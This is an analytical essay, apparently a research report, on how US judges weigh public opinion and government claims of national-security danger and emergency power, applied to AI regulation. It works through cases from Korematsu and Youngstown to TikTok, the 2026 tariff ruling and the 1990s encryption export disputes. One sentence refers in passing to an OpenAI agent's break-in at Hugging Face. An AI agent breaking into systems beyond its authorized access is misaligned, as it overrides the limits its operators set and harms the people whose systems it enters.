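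This would matter for AI, since a Supreme Court ruling on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books would surely make the front page. But Casillas and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant. They also point out that a ruling may reach the front page because it defies public opinion, which would make front-page rulings look less responsive than they are. Later researchers have found the opposite pattern, that justices follow public opinion only in prominent cases. The evidence leaves unclear whether publicity would make justices more or less attentive to the public in an AI case.

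### Why a correlation does not settle the cause

Epstein, who also led the main wartime study, and Martin analyzed 5,675 individual Supreme Court cases from 1958 to 2008 instead of yearly totals. This let them account for factors such as how the lower court had ruled and which side the federal government took. The table gives their estimates of the probability that the Court reached a liberal decision in civil liberties cases.

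| Lower court's decision | Most conservative public mood | Most liberal public mood |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 59% | 71% |
| Liberal | 33% | 46% |

These 12- and 13-point differences compare the extremes of public opinion over fifty years, so an ordinary change in opinion would have a much smaller effect. For comparison, replacing the period's most conservative middle justice with its most liberal one raised the probability of overturning a conservative ruling from 55% to 78%.

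Epstein and Martin declined to conclude that public opinion had influenced the Court, because their model might have left out something important and they had not tested how the influence would work. The justices could have been reacting to the same events as the public. Public mood also failed to predict decisions about the courts' own powers, including disputes over standing, which judges can use to avoid deciding a case about AI.

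Researchers faced the same problem studying trial judges during the Vietnam War. Beverly Cook found in 1977 that federal judges became more lenient toward draft offenders as the public turned against the war. Two years later, Herbert Kritzer countered that sentences had not followed public opinion, and that the judges might have had their own doubts about the war.

### A link that may have ended in the 1960s

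In *Does the US Supreme Court Respond to Public Opinion?*, Johnson and Strother (2021) argue that there is little relationship between public opinion and the Court's decisions to explain. Across all terms from 1952 to 2018, they found the familiar pattern that when the public was one point more liberal, so were the Court's decisions. But when they divided the period by chief justice, the link was positive only under Earl Warren, who led the Court until 1969, and William Rehnquist. It fell just short of statistical significance under Warren and was weak under Rehnquist. There was no link under Warren Burger. Under John Roberts, the current chief justice, the link was negative, meaning the Court's decisions were more conservative when the public was more liberal.

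The link disappeared when they combined all the terms after the Warren Court, when they looked at individual cases, and when they allowed for a delay and for the justices' ideology. Their longer article, *The Supreme Court’s (Surprising?) Indifference to Public Opinion* (2021), reports the same result for reversals alone, the type of decision that Casillas and colleagues had studied. The older findings may therefore reflect the coincidence of a very liberal Court and a very liberal public.

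Dividing the period by chief justice makes real effects harder to detect, especially since the public mood varies so little. That is a fair objection to Johnson and Strother's results for each chief justice, but it doesn't apply to their finding of no relationship over the full fifty years. They haven't proved that justices ignore the public, and don't claim to, but their work makes a large direct effect on today's Court unlikely.

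Recent surveys also suggest that the Court can move away from the public quickly. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey...*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) asked Americans in 2010, 2020 and 2021 how they would decide 32 major questions before the Court. The justices faced the same questions, so both groups could be placed on one scale. The Court was close to the average American in 2010 and 2020. After Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it moved close to the average Republican, to the right of about three quarters of Americans.

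In *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026) extend their surveys to 2025 and estimate that the Court was to the right of the average American in all six survey years, though the gap was statistically significant in only three. The gap narrowed in 2023, after the public backlash to the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and again in 2025. The Court's middle justice had not changed, so the justices may have moderated their decisions to protect the Court. Or they may just have chosen cases in which conservative rulings were more popular, such as the one that ended race-based college admissions.

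This gap makes the erosion argument harder to test. A Court to the right of the public may side with AI companies against regulators because it often sides with businesses, whether or not China comes up.

### Elected state judges

Federal judges never face voters, but most state supreme court justices must win elections or persuade elected officials to reappoint them. Public opinion could therefore matter more in state courts, which hear many liability suits.

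*Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly, 2014) covers over 12,000 votes by state justices in more than 2,000 death penalty cases from 1980 to 2006. Some states changed how they selected judges during those years, so the data include the same judges under two systems. For the years after 1986, the table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that a justice would uphold a death sentence.

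| How justices keep their seats | With a bare majority for the death penalty, compared with partisan elections | For each additional point of public support |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan elections | (baseline) | +2 |
| Nonpartisan elections | +35 to +45 | about 0 |
| Yes-or-no retention votes | +17 to +27 | about 0 |
| Reappointment by politicians | no clear difference | +1 to +2 |

Justices followed public opinion most closely when they faced nonpartisan elections, which reformers had introduced partly to keep politics out of the courts. Canes-Wrone and colleagues suggest this is because, without a party label on the ballot, an attack advertisement may be all that voters know about a judge. When the ballot does show a party, voters may rely on it and ignore the advertisement.

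The researchers found these patterns only after 1986, when California voters removed three supreme court justices whom an interest group had attacked over their death penalty votes. The judges' incentives seem to have changed when they saw that they could lose their jobs over a single unpopular issue.

Environmental law is a better comparison for AI than the death penalty, which stirs voters more than most legal questions do. Environmental and AI law both involve permits, violations and damages. *Judicial Elections, Public Opinion, and Decisions on Lower-Salience Issues* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Semet, 2018) examined over 5,000 votes in nearly 1,000 environmental cases heard by 40 state supreme courts between 1990 and 2014. It found no significant effect of public opinion under any system of selecting judges.

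The exception was a few states where campaign advertisements had attacked a sitting justice over an environmental ruling. In the years after such an advertisement, a ten-point rise in public support for environmental protection made a justice 18 or 19 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the advertisements had run five years earlier, which suggests that the advertisements themselves made the difference. But the estimate rests on only a handful of campaigns.

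Judicial elections may also affect how much plaintiffs win. Tabarrok and Helland (1999), in *Court Politics*, reasoned that elected judges would favor local plaintiffs, who vote, over out-of-state companies, which don't. In *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2002), they found significantly different awards in states with partisan judicial elections, even after accounting for injuries, incomes and poverty. To separate the effect of elections from that of state law, they used cases in which appointed federal judges apply state law.

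Many leading AI developers are based in California, so a judge elected in another state might have a reason to rule against them. But an out-of-state company can often move a private lawsuit to federal court, where judges are not elected. The incentive is weaker in California's suit against OpenAI, because OpenAI is a local company.

### What the public wants on AI

Elected politicians' choices are an indirect clue to what the public wants on AI. Congress rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and the states kept regulating after President Trump warned them not to. The legislators apparently did not expect voters to punish them for these choices.

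This is weak evidence, because legislators also answer to donors and party leaders, and some may have opposed the moratorium only to protect their states' powers.

Even a direct measure of public worry about AI would not show which rulings people want. A person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a court to order damages or uphold a particular statute. Fear of AI might also lead people to support broad federal powers over AI companies, including powers that weaken the states.

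Competition with China could reduce public support for regulating AI. Many people who think AI is moving too fast might still object if the United States slowed down alone. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether they would accept stricter rules even if China caught up. An AI company's lawyer would present a judge with the same choice. The advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" were meant to make voters see the issue this way.

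### Which way opinion pushes

If the states' AI laws reflect what voters want, public opinion undercuts the erosion argument more than it supports it. A judge who wanted to please those voters would have little reason to loosen the rules on AI developers. But the effect is probably weak in federal court. Federal judges have life tenure, and researchers still disagree about whether the Supreme Court responds to public opinion at all.

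The public mood index may also miss what people think about AI. It measures how liberal or conservative the public is, but leading politicians of both parties have warned against falling behind on AI. The studies of the Supreme Court therefore can't predict how justices would respond to a concern that both parties share.

If judges instead react to the same events as everyone else, incidents such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face may alarm some of them. Those judges might then see both AI itself and the prospect of losing to China as emergencies. Such a judge could accept the government's claim of danger and still rule against a developer.

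Public opinion is most likely to matter in states that elect their judges, if AI becomes a campaign issue. An opponent could attack a justice for letting an AI company escape responsibility for an accident, and other justices would notice. But Canes-Wrone, Clark and Semet cite research showing that business groups often pay for advertisements that call a judge soft on crime, because voters care more about crime than about the rulings that business dislikes. An AI company could use the same method, without mentioning AI, to remove a judge who had ruled against it, even where most voters agreed with the ruling.

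## How judges treat claims of danger and claims of emergency power

Federal judges have little reason to follow voters, but they hear directly from the government in court. When its lawyers invoke national security, they may be making a claim of danger, such as that a foreign company will pass Americans' data to Chinese intelligence, or a claim of power, such as that some law lets the President ban the company. A judge can believe the danger is real and still find that no law allows the response.

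The famous rulings suggest that judges defer more readily to the government's claims of danger than to its claims of emergency power. If the pattern is real, judges give the government extra leeway in emergencies mostly by not checking its facts, and a president who lacks legal authority gains much less from declaring an emergency.

### Why a judge might accept facts without checking them

In fact deference, a judge treats the government's conclusion as a reason to stop weighing the evidence. This goes further than weighing the evidence and finding the government's witnesses convincing. Judges can defer on whether a danger exists, how likely it is, or whether a milder measure would prevent it.

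Supporters of fact deference usually argue that officials have secret intelligence and trained analysts, and that people could die if a judge wrongly dismisses a warning. Critics usually object that the same officials want to win the lawsuit and control much of the evidence. Chesney (2009), in *National Security Fact Deference*, found deference justified only in limited circumstances, and hoped that a clear theory would help judges to "identify and curb unwarranted claims". *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases*, a reply in the same law review, agreed with him that such claims bring important values into conflict.

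### The army's word on Japanese Americans

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorized military commanders to exclude people from parts of the country, and Congress made it a crime to disobey the commanders' orders. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, imposed a night curfew on everyone of Japanese ancestry there and then ordered them to leave. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens.

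Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, defied both orders. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction for breaking the curfew and avoided ruling on the removal order. The government had argued that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and that the army had no time to find out which ones. The justices said they could not reject this judgment as unfounded.

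Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, refused to leave his home area and was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to laws that burden a single race, then accepted the army's view that removal was necessary. A judge who announces a strict test but applies a lenient one has probably bent the law. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that no court had taken evidence on whether the order was necessary. The Court relied on DeWitt's own unsworn account, on which nobody had cross-examined him.

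Much of that account was false, and some government lawyers knew it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had both contradicted DeWitt's claims that people on the coast were signaling to enemy ships. A naval intelligence officer had concluded that the few disloyal people could be identified individually. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, warned the Solicitor General that keeping the officer's conclusion from the Court in *Hirabayashi* might amount to suppressing evidence, but the Court never learned of it.

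War Department officials also had DeWitt change his final report and destroyed copies of the original. He had written that the army could never reliably separate loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans, however long it took, which undercut the government's argument that there was too little time to do so.

The legal historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the records in the early 1980s. Hirabayashi and Korematsu had served their sentences long before, so they filed a rare petition called *coram nobis*, which asks a court to correct a fundamental error in an old criminal case. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983, finding that the government had withheld information and misled the courts. In 1986 a judge in Seattle vacated Hirabayashi's conviction for defying the removal order but let the curfew conviction stand, reasoning that a curfew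 was a lighter burden. In 1987 a federal appeals court ordered him to vacate that conviction too.

The government hid records from the justices, so *Korematsu* partly shows what happens when a government lies to a court. But Jackson and two other justices dissented without seeing those records, so the majority could have noticed how little evidence it had. The Court's deference to the government on facts also made the deception easier, because nobody had to defend DeWitt's claims under questioning.

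The trial courts that cleared the two men could not overturn the Supreme Court's reasoning. The justices did not repudiate *Korematsu* until *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when they called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided". In the same opinion they upheld, 5–4, a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, again largely accepting a president's account of the danger.

### The hydrogen bomb article

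In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, and several cabinet members gave sworn statements about the danger. Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he granted a preliminary injunction.

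Warren explained that a mistake against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, while a mistake against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. His reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *D* the harm from wrongly allowing publication, and *S* the harm from wrongly forbidding it. A judge who wants to minimize expected harm will forbid publication if

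*pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which is the same as *p* > *S* / (*S* + *D*).

If wrongful censorship would be as harmful as the catastrophe the government fears, the government has to show that the danger is more likely than not. If the catastrophe would be 999 times as harmful, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough. A judge who reasons this way hardly needs to examine the evidence, because almost any credible official can establish a chance that small.

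The reasoning works less well when both sides can claim a catastrophe. A state that wants to keep a dangerous AI model off the market could describe a disaster as large as the one the model's developer predicts if China takes the lead. The judge would then have to examine the evidence after all, to compare the probabilities of the two disasters.

The injunction in *Progressive* seems to have achieved little. While it was in force, the magazine's side learned that a government library had left reports with similar information on its open shelves. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren had been right.

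Eight years earlier, while the Vietnam War was still going on, the Supreme Court had refused 6–3 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. It held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were history rather than weapon designs, and because no statute had authorized an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorized one for nuclear secrets.

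### A two-page memorandum on Xiaomi

In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing would have required Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares. The statute allowed the department to list a company owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry, or one that belonged to a firm affiliated with China's defense industry.

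In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that courts owe an agency "heightened deference" on national security, but he still required officials to explain how their facts led to their conclusion. The department's two-page memorandum explaining its decision rested on two facts. A Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in 5G networks and AI, which the department considered essential to modern warfare.

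Contreras found nothing in the memorandum that connected these facts to the legal definition. The memorandum also misquoted the definition. It left out the requirement that a defense-linked firm own or control the company, so mere affiliation with the defense industry would have been enough. In court, government lawyers cited dictionaries to argue that Xiaomi could be "affiliated" with the military if the two had a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics".

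The judge granted a preliminary injunction three days before the restrictions were due to begin. According to the Cato Institute, he found that the department lacked substantial evidence and called its process "deeply flawed". Two months later, the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

*Xiaomi* shows that a court can weigh the evidence for a security argument about China and AI and reject the argument. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the department's case was unusually weak. The judge might well have accepted a better-prepared memorandum.

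Congress has since allowed the department to list more kinds of companies. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explained in a case about the drone maker DJI that the newer law also covers companies that contribute to China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian industry for military purposes. A trial judge upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, after reviewing the department's evidence.

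The appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2026, but on different grounds. Garcia (2026) wrote for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the department should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before listing it. The government had argued that national security excused it from giving notice, and that a company with advance warning might hide its ties to Beijing. The judges were not persuaded because the government had no specific reason to expect this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the department was watching it.

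The win had limited practical value, because the department had put Hesai on a new list in June. DJI won only part of its appeal, in an opinion that Garcia also wrote. Still, a right to reply makes it less dangerous for judges to defer to the government on facts, because the company can put contrary evidence into the record for a judge to compare with the government's.

### The forced sale of TikTok

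In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on the app's 170 million American users and secretly change which videos they saw. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated freedom of speech.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law based only on concerns about data collection. The law's other justification, preventing manipulation of the videos users see, concerns the content of speech and could have triggered the strictest constitutional test. The justices avoided that test by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without restricting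 much more speech than necessary.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, or that China could misuse it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because the Chinese government had better ways to spy. The Court replied that the government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The evidence included Chinese laws that require companies to assist the intelligence services and a long record of Chinese efforts to gather data on Americans. The justices did not require proof that China had obtained American users' data through ByteDance, and the evidence included none.

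The Court was equally deferential about alternatives. TikTok had proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had spent two years negotiating with the government. The Court declined to decide whether these would work as well, because intermediate scrutiny lets the government choose among measures unless the one it chooses is substantially broader than necessary.

Only part of the Court's deference came from national security. The rule that judges must respect Congress's predictions came from a dispute over cable television. But the Court added that it owed the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect because the law concerned national security and foreign policy. It might have examined TikTok's alternatives more closely if the owner had been Canadian, although a Canadian owner would also have posed less of a threat.

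The Court also moved quickly, hearing argument on January 10 and ruling on January 17, two days before the ban was due to begin. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, complained of having only two weeks and had "serious reservations" about the choice of test. But the lower court had upheld the law even assuming that the strictest test applied, so the choice may not have changed the result. The justices also refused to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. In *Progressive*, by contrast, Warren had relied partly on secret statements that the magazine's editors did not see.

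Three days after the ruling, President Trump told the Justice Department to temporarily stop enforcing the law, and he later extended the delay several times. The delay suggests that the danger was less urgent than the timetable of the case implied, though a new president may reasonably weigh a danger differently.

### The steel seizure

The best-known ruling against a claim of emergency power also came during a war. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union planned a national strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. In the order, he called steel "indispensable" to nearly all weapons, to the atomic energy program and to the economy on which military strength depended.

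The steel companies sued. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that a government lawyer told the trial judge that courts had no power to control a president's actions in an emergency. The judge ruled for the companies, and in June the Supreme Court agreed with him 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom.

Black (1952) wrote the Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, eight years after writing *Korematsu*. He reasoned that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures, and it dismissed the procedure in one as too slow. Black found that the Constitution did not let a commander in chief seize private property at home to stop a labor dispute. Because neither source authorized the seizure, he did not need to decide how badly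 the army needed steel.

Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later courts have relied on far more. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The President's power is at its greatest. Judges should presume that the action is valid, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
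2. **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** The President must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result will probably depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. **Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication.** The President's power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

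Jackson then decided which category the steel seizure fell into. The government conceded that Congress had not authorized it, which ruled out the strongest category. The seizure did not fit the middle category, where Congress has been silent, because Congress had passed laws that let the government seize plants that failed to fill compulsory orders, buy property through condemnation, and delay strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of these methods. Only the weakest category remained, so the government had to show that Congress could not control such seizures at all.

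The government's lawyers cited three clauses of the Constitution. Jackson did not accept that the clause giving the President "the executive power" granted every power an executive could have. The lawyers also cited the President's command of the armed forces, but Jackson noted that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supplying them. He added that it would be alarming if a president could gain control over the economy by sending troops abroad. Finally, he found that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out did not authorize this seizure, since no law provided for it.

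Truman came closer to winning than the vote suggests. Justice Tom Clark, also in the majority, believed that a president has broad powers in a grave emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had. Justice Harold Burton also relied on the procedures Congress had set, and left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion. At least some of the six votes might have gone the other way if Congress had never legislated, so a claim of danger can help to create presidential power in Jackson's twilight zone.

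In his dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson described the danger at length, citing more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, the size of the Soviet forces and the shortage of steel. None of it persuaded the majority, which objected to the President's claim of authority. After the ruling, the union went on strike for 53 days.

Some scholars doubted that courts would still follow *Youngstown* in a more frightening emergency. Sidak argued in *The Price of Experience* that the September 11 attacks had "supplanted" it as a guide to what courts would do. *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) was evidence against that prediction. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that President Bush could not try terrorism suspects before military commissions that broke the rules Congress had set.

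### Price controls that Congress had approved

A government can go much further when a statute authorizes its actions. In 1942 Congress let a federal official set maximum prices across most of the economy to stop wartime inflation. A seller had 60 days to protest a price rule to the official and could then appeal only to a special court. If prosecutors later charged the seller with breaking the rule, the trial judge could not consider whether it was valid.

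Prosecutors charged Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts beef seller, with selling above the maximum price. He had never filed a protest against the price, and the trial court did not let him argue that it was unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3, finding that Congress had given the official who set prices enough guidance and Yakus a fair chance to object. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress may choose which court hears a challenge but may not make a court punish someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule is constitutional.

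The judges in *Yakus* seem to have followed a statute that required deference rather than bent the law, but it is unclear whether the Court would have accepted the same statute in peacetime. In 1978 Justice Lewis Powell suggested that *Yakus* might rest on Congress's war powers, and he doubted that a similar limit on judicial review in the Clean Air Act was constitutional. That limit stayed in the law, so such limits were not confined to wartime. Either way, Congress can do more to shield a measure from judges than a president can by declaring an emergency.

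### The emergency tariffs of 2025

President Trump tested that limit in 2025. He declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in response to an unusual foreign threat. Tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

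In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of three conservative and three liberal justices. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the power to "regulate" something does not ordinarily include the power to tax it. The government could not name any other statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The act lists nine things a president may do to imports, such as blocking or prohibiting them, and none raises revenue.

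Only Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in a further argument based on the major questions doctrine, so this part of the opinion is not binding. Under the doctrine, a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear permission from Congress. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, and quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The three liberal justices also rejected the President's claim, but they thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

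The justices never asked whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies. Roberts disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". Justice Brett Kavanaugh also focused on the statute in his dissent, arguing that tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

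The ruling is a limited guide to other emergencies. An analysis in Lawfare stresses the government's concession that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. The government could not concede the same about commanding troops, and would not have to. The Court also left the act's other powers alone, so a president can still use the act to block transactions with foreign companies.

The practical effect was smaller too. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but higher courts let the government keep collecting them until the Supreme Court decided nine months later. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute within hours of the decision. The ruling still constrained the President, because that statute caps such tariffs at 15% and 150 days.

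### Do judges yield more on facts than on power?

Two pairs of cases come close to a controlled test. In the first, the Supreme Court accepted the army's word on the danger in *Korematsu*. On the same day, it ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, a Japanese American whom the government was holding in a camp although it admitted she was loyal, because neither Congress nor the President had authorized the detention of loyal citizens.

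The comparison is imperfect because the government conceded Endo's loyalty, so it could not claim she was dangerous. The ruling also required little change in policy, because the army had announced the day before that it would let most Japanese Americans return to the West Coast.

The other pair of cases concerns TikTok. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban it under the same emergency act that he later used for tariffs, citing the danger of Chinese data collection. Federal judges blocked the ban because it exceeded his powers under the act. Congress later passed a law about TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. The government alleged much the same danger both times, though it had gathered more evidence by the second case.

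There are counterexamples for both kinds of claim. Judges rejected claims of danger in *Xiaomi* and the Pentagon Papers case, and a judge recently did so in one of Anthropic's suits. The clearest counterexample on emergency power is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter had agreed to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court found no authorization for this in the emergency act but upheld the suspension because Congress had shown general acceptance of broad presidential action in such matters. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against emergency actions that no statute authorizes, and in 2026 the majority dealt with the case by calling it exceedingly narrow.

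Courts can also find presidential authority in a vague statute. In 1975 an appeals court decided that the words "regulate" and "importation", in an older emergency law, let President Nixon impose a temporary tariff. Howell and Ahmed's statistics support this, since the wartime advantage they found was in cases about what statutes mean. Judges may resist a president who has almost no text to rely on, but still read an ambiguous text in the president's favor during a war.

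Sorting the cases by what Congress had done gives a clearer pattern than sorting them by facts and power:

| Congress's position | Government won | Government lost |
|---|---|---|
| Had authorized this kind of measure | *Hirabayashi*, *Korematsu*, *Yakus*, *Progressive*, *Hawaii*, *TikTok* (2025) | *Xiaomi*, *Hesai* |
| Had not authorized it | *Dames & Moore* | *Endo*, *Youngstown*, Pentagon Papers, *Hamdan*, TikTok ban (2020), tariffs (2026) |

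The government won six of the eight cases in which Congress supported its action and one of the seven in which Congress did not. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the counts prove little on their own. The original hypothesis is hard to test because judges accepted weak claims of danger mostly when Congress had also approved the measure, so either the claimed danger or the approval could explain the result.

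Judges have good reasons to prefer ruling on whether the government has a power over ruling on whether a danger is real. They regard interpreting statutes as their own job, while rejecting a claim of danger requires them to contradict generals and intelligence officers. The government can also ask Congress for a power that a judge finds it lacks, but no later statute can repair the damage if a judge dismisses a danger that turns out to be real.

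A court might apply Jackson's categories to a president who tried to cancel state AI laws by order alone. Congress has not authorized this, and in 2025 it rejected a moratorium on such laws. In *Youngstown*, several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had once rejected a proposal to allow seizures. A judge today might give a failed bill less weight, since bills fail for many reasons. But even if the judge treated Congress as silent, the president would have to rely on warnings about China to make up for the lack of a statute, and such warnings were not enough in the TikTok litigation in 2020.

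Courts would give the same warnings much more weight if Congress passed a law overriding state rules. A developer or official defending that law could cite *TikTok* and would need only a reasonable inference that state rules help China. But if Congress also let the government block unsafe models, as the Senate draft would, officials could claim the same deference when they ordered a developer to take its model off the market.

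## Export controls on encryption and on AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. This tightened the rules on AI developers, whereas the erosion argument assumes that a government will use judicial deference to loosen them. The closest precedent is the encryption dispute of the 1990s, in which the security argument favored a restriction on American software and the competitiveness argument favored lifting it. Three lawsuits over that restriction reached the federal courts.

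### Software on the munitions list

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies were almost the only users of encryption for most of history. By the 1990s, banks, online shops and ordinary computer users needed it too. American officials feared that strong encryption would stop intelligence agencies from reading the messages they intercepted from hostile foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers.

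The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items count as "defense articles". The State Department put encryption software on its Munitions List, together with tanks, radar and body armor, and exporting any listed item required a license.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control over nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed a license. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes the licensing process. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

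The rules defined "export" broadly enough to include posting encryption software on the internet, unless the author took precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it. Unlike other software, encryption software remained controlled even if it was already public or available from foreign sources. Printed code was exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a machine could easily scan.

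The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Manufacturers could make a strong product for Americans and a weak one for export, but according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, they often made only the weak one and sold it everywhere.

### Karn: a book and a diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several encryption methods. Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it. Other software has to translate it into object code, a string of 0s and 1s, before a computer can run it.

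The department replied that it did not control the book. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department classified the diskette as a defense article and rejected both of his appeals.

Karn sued, claiming that the different treatment was arbitrary and violated his freedom of speech. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government on every claim. He dismissed the claim of arbitrary treatment because Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the President designates as defense articles. Karn argued that the bar protected only the wording of the list, and that a judge could still decide whether the list covered a particular diskette. Richey found this reading strained and feared it would lead every disappointed exporter to sue.

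Both sides agreed that the bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Richey also had to consider the free speech claim. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government objected to what the code could do rather than to any idea it expressed.

Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, and the National Security Agency could break some of it. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. Even if it were a factual dispute, he wrote, "it is not one into which this Court can or will delve".

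Richey was following a statute when he dismissed the claim of arbitrary treatment, but no statute required him to defer on the speech claim. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court must decide whether a restriction serves its purpose, and Richey mostly accepted the government's word that this one did. This is fact deference, and it comes close to bending, though he gave some reasons of his own, including that a diskette saves a foreign user the work of typing or scanning the code.

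Karn appealed, but the rules moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without deciding the constitutional questions. That order was unpublished and is not precedent. Richey's opinion still stands, but it does not bind other judges.

### Bernstein: a victory that the court withdrew

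Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle that could turn a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The program left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him he needed a license to publish the program, his written instructions and an academic paper about it. It later dropped the requirement for the paper.

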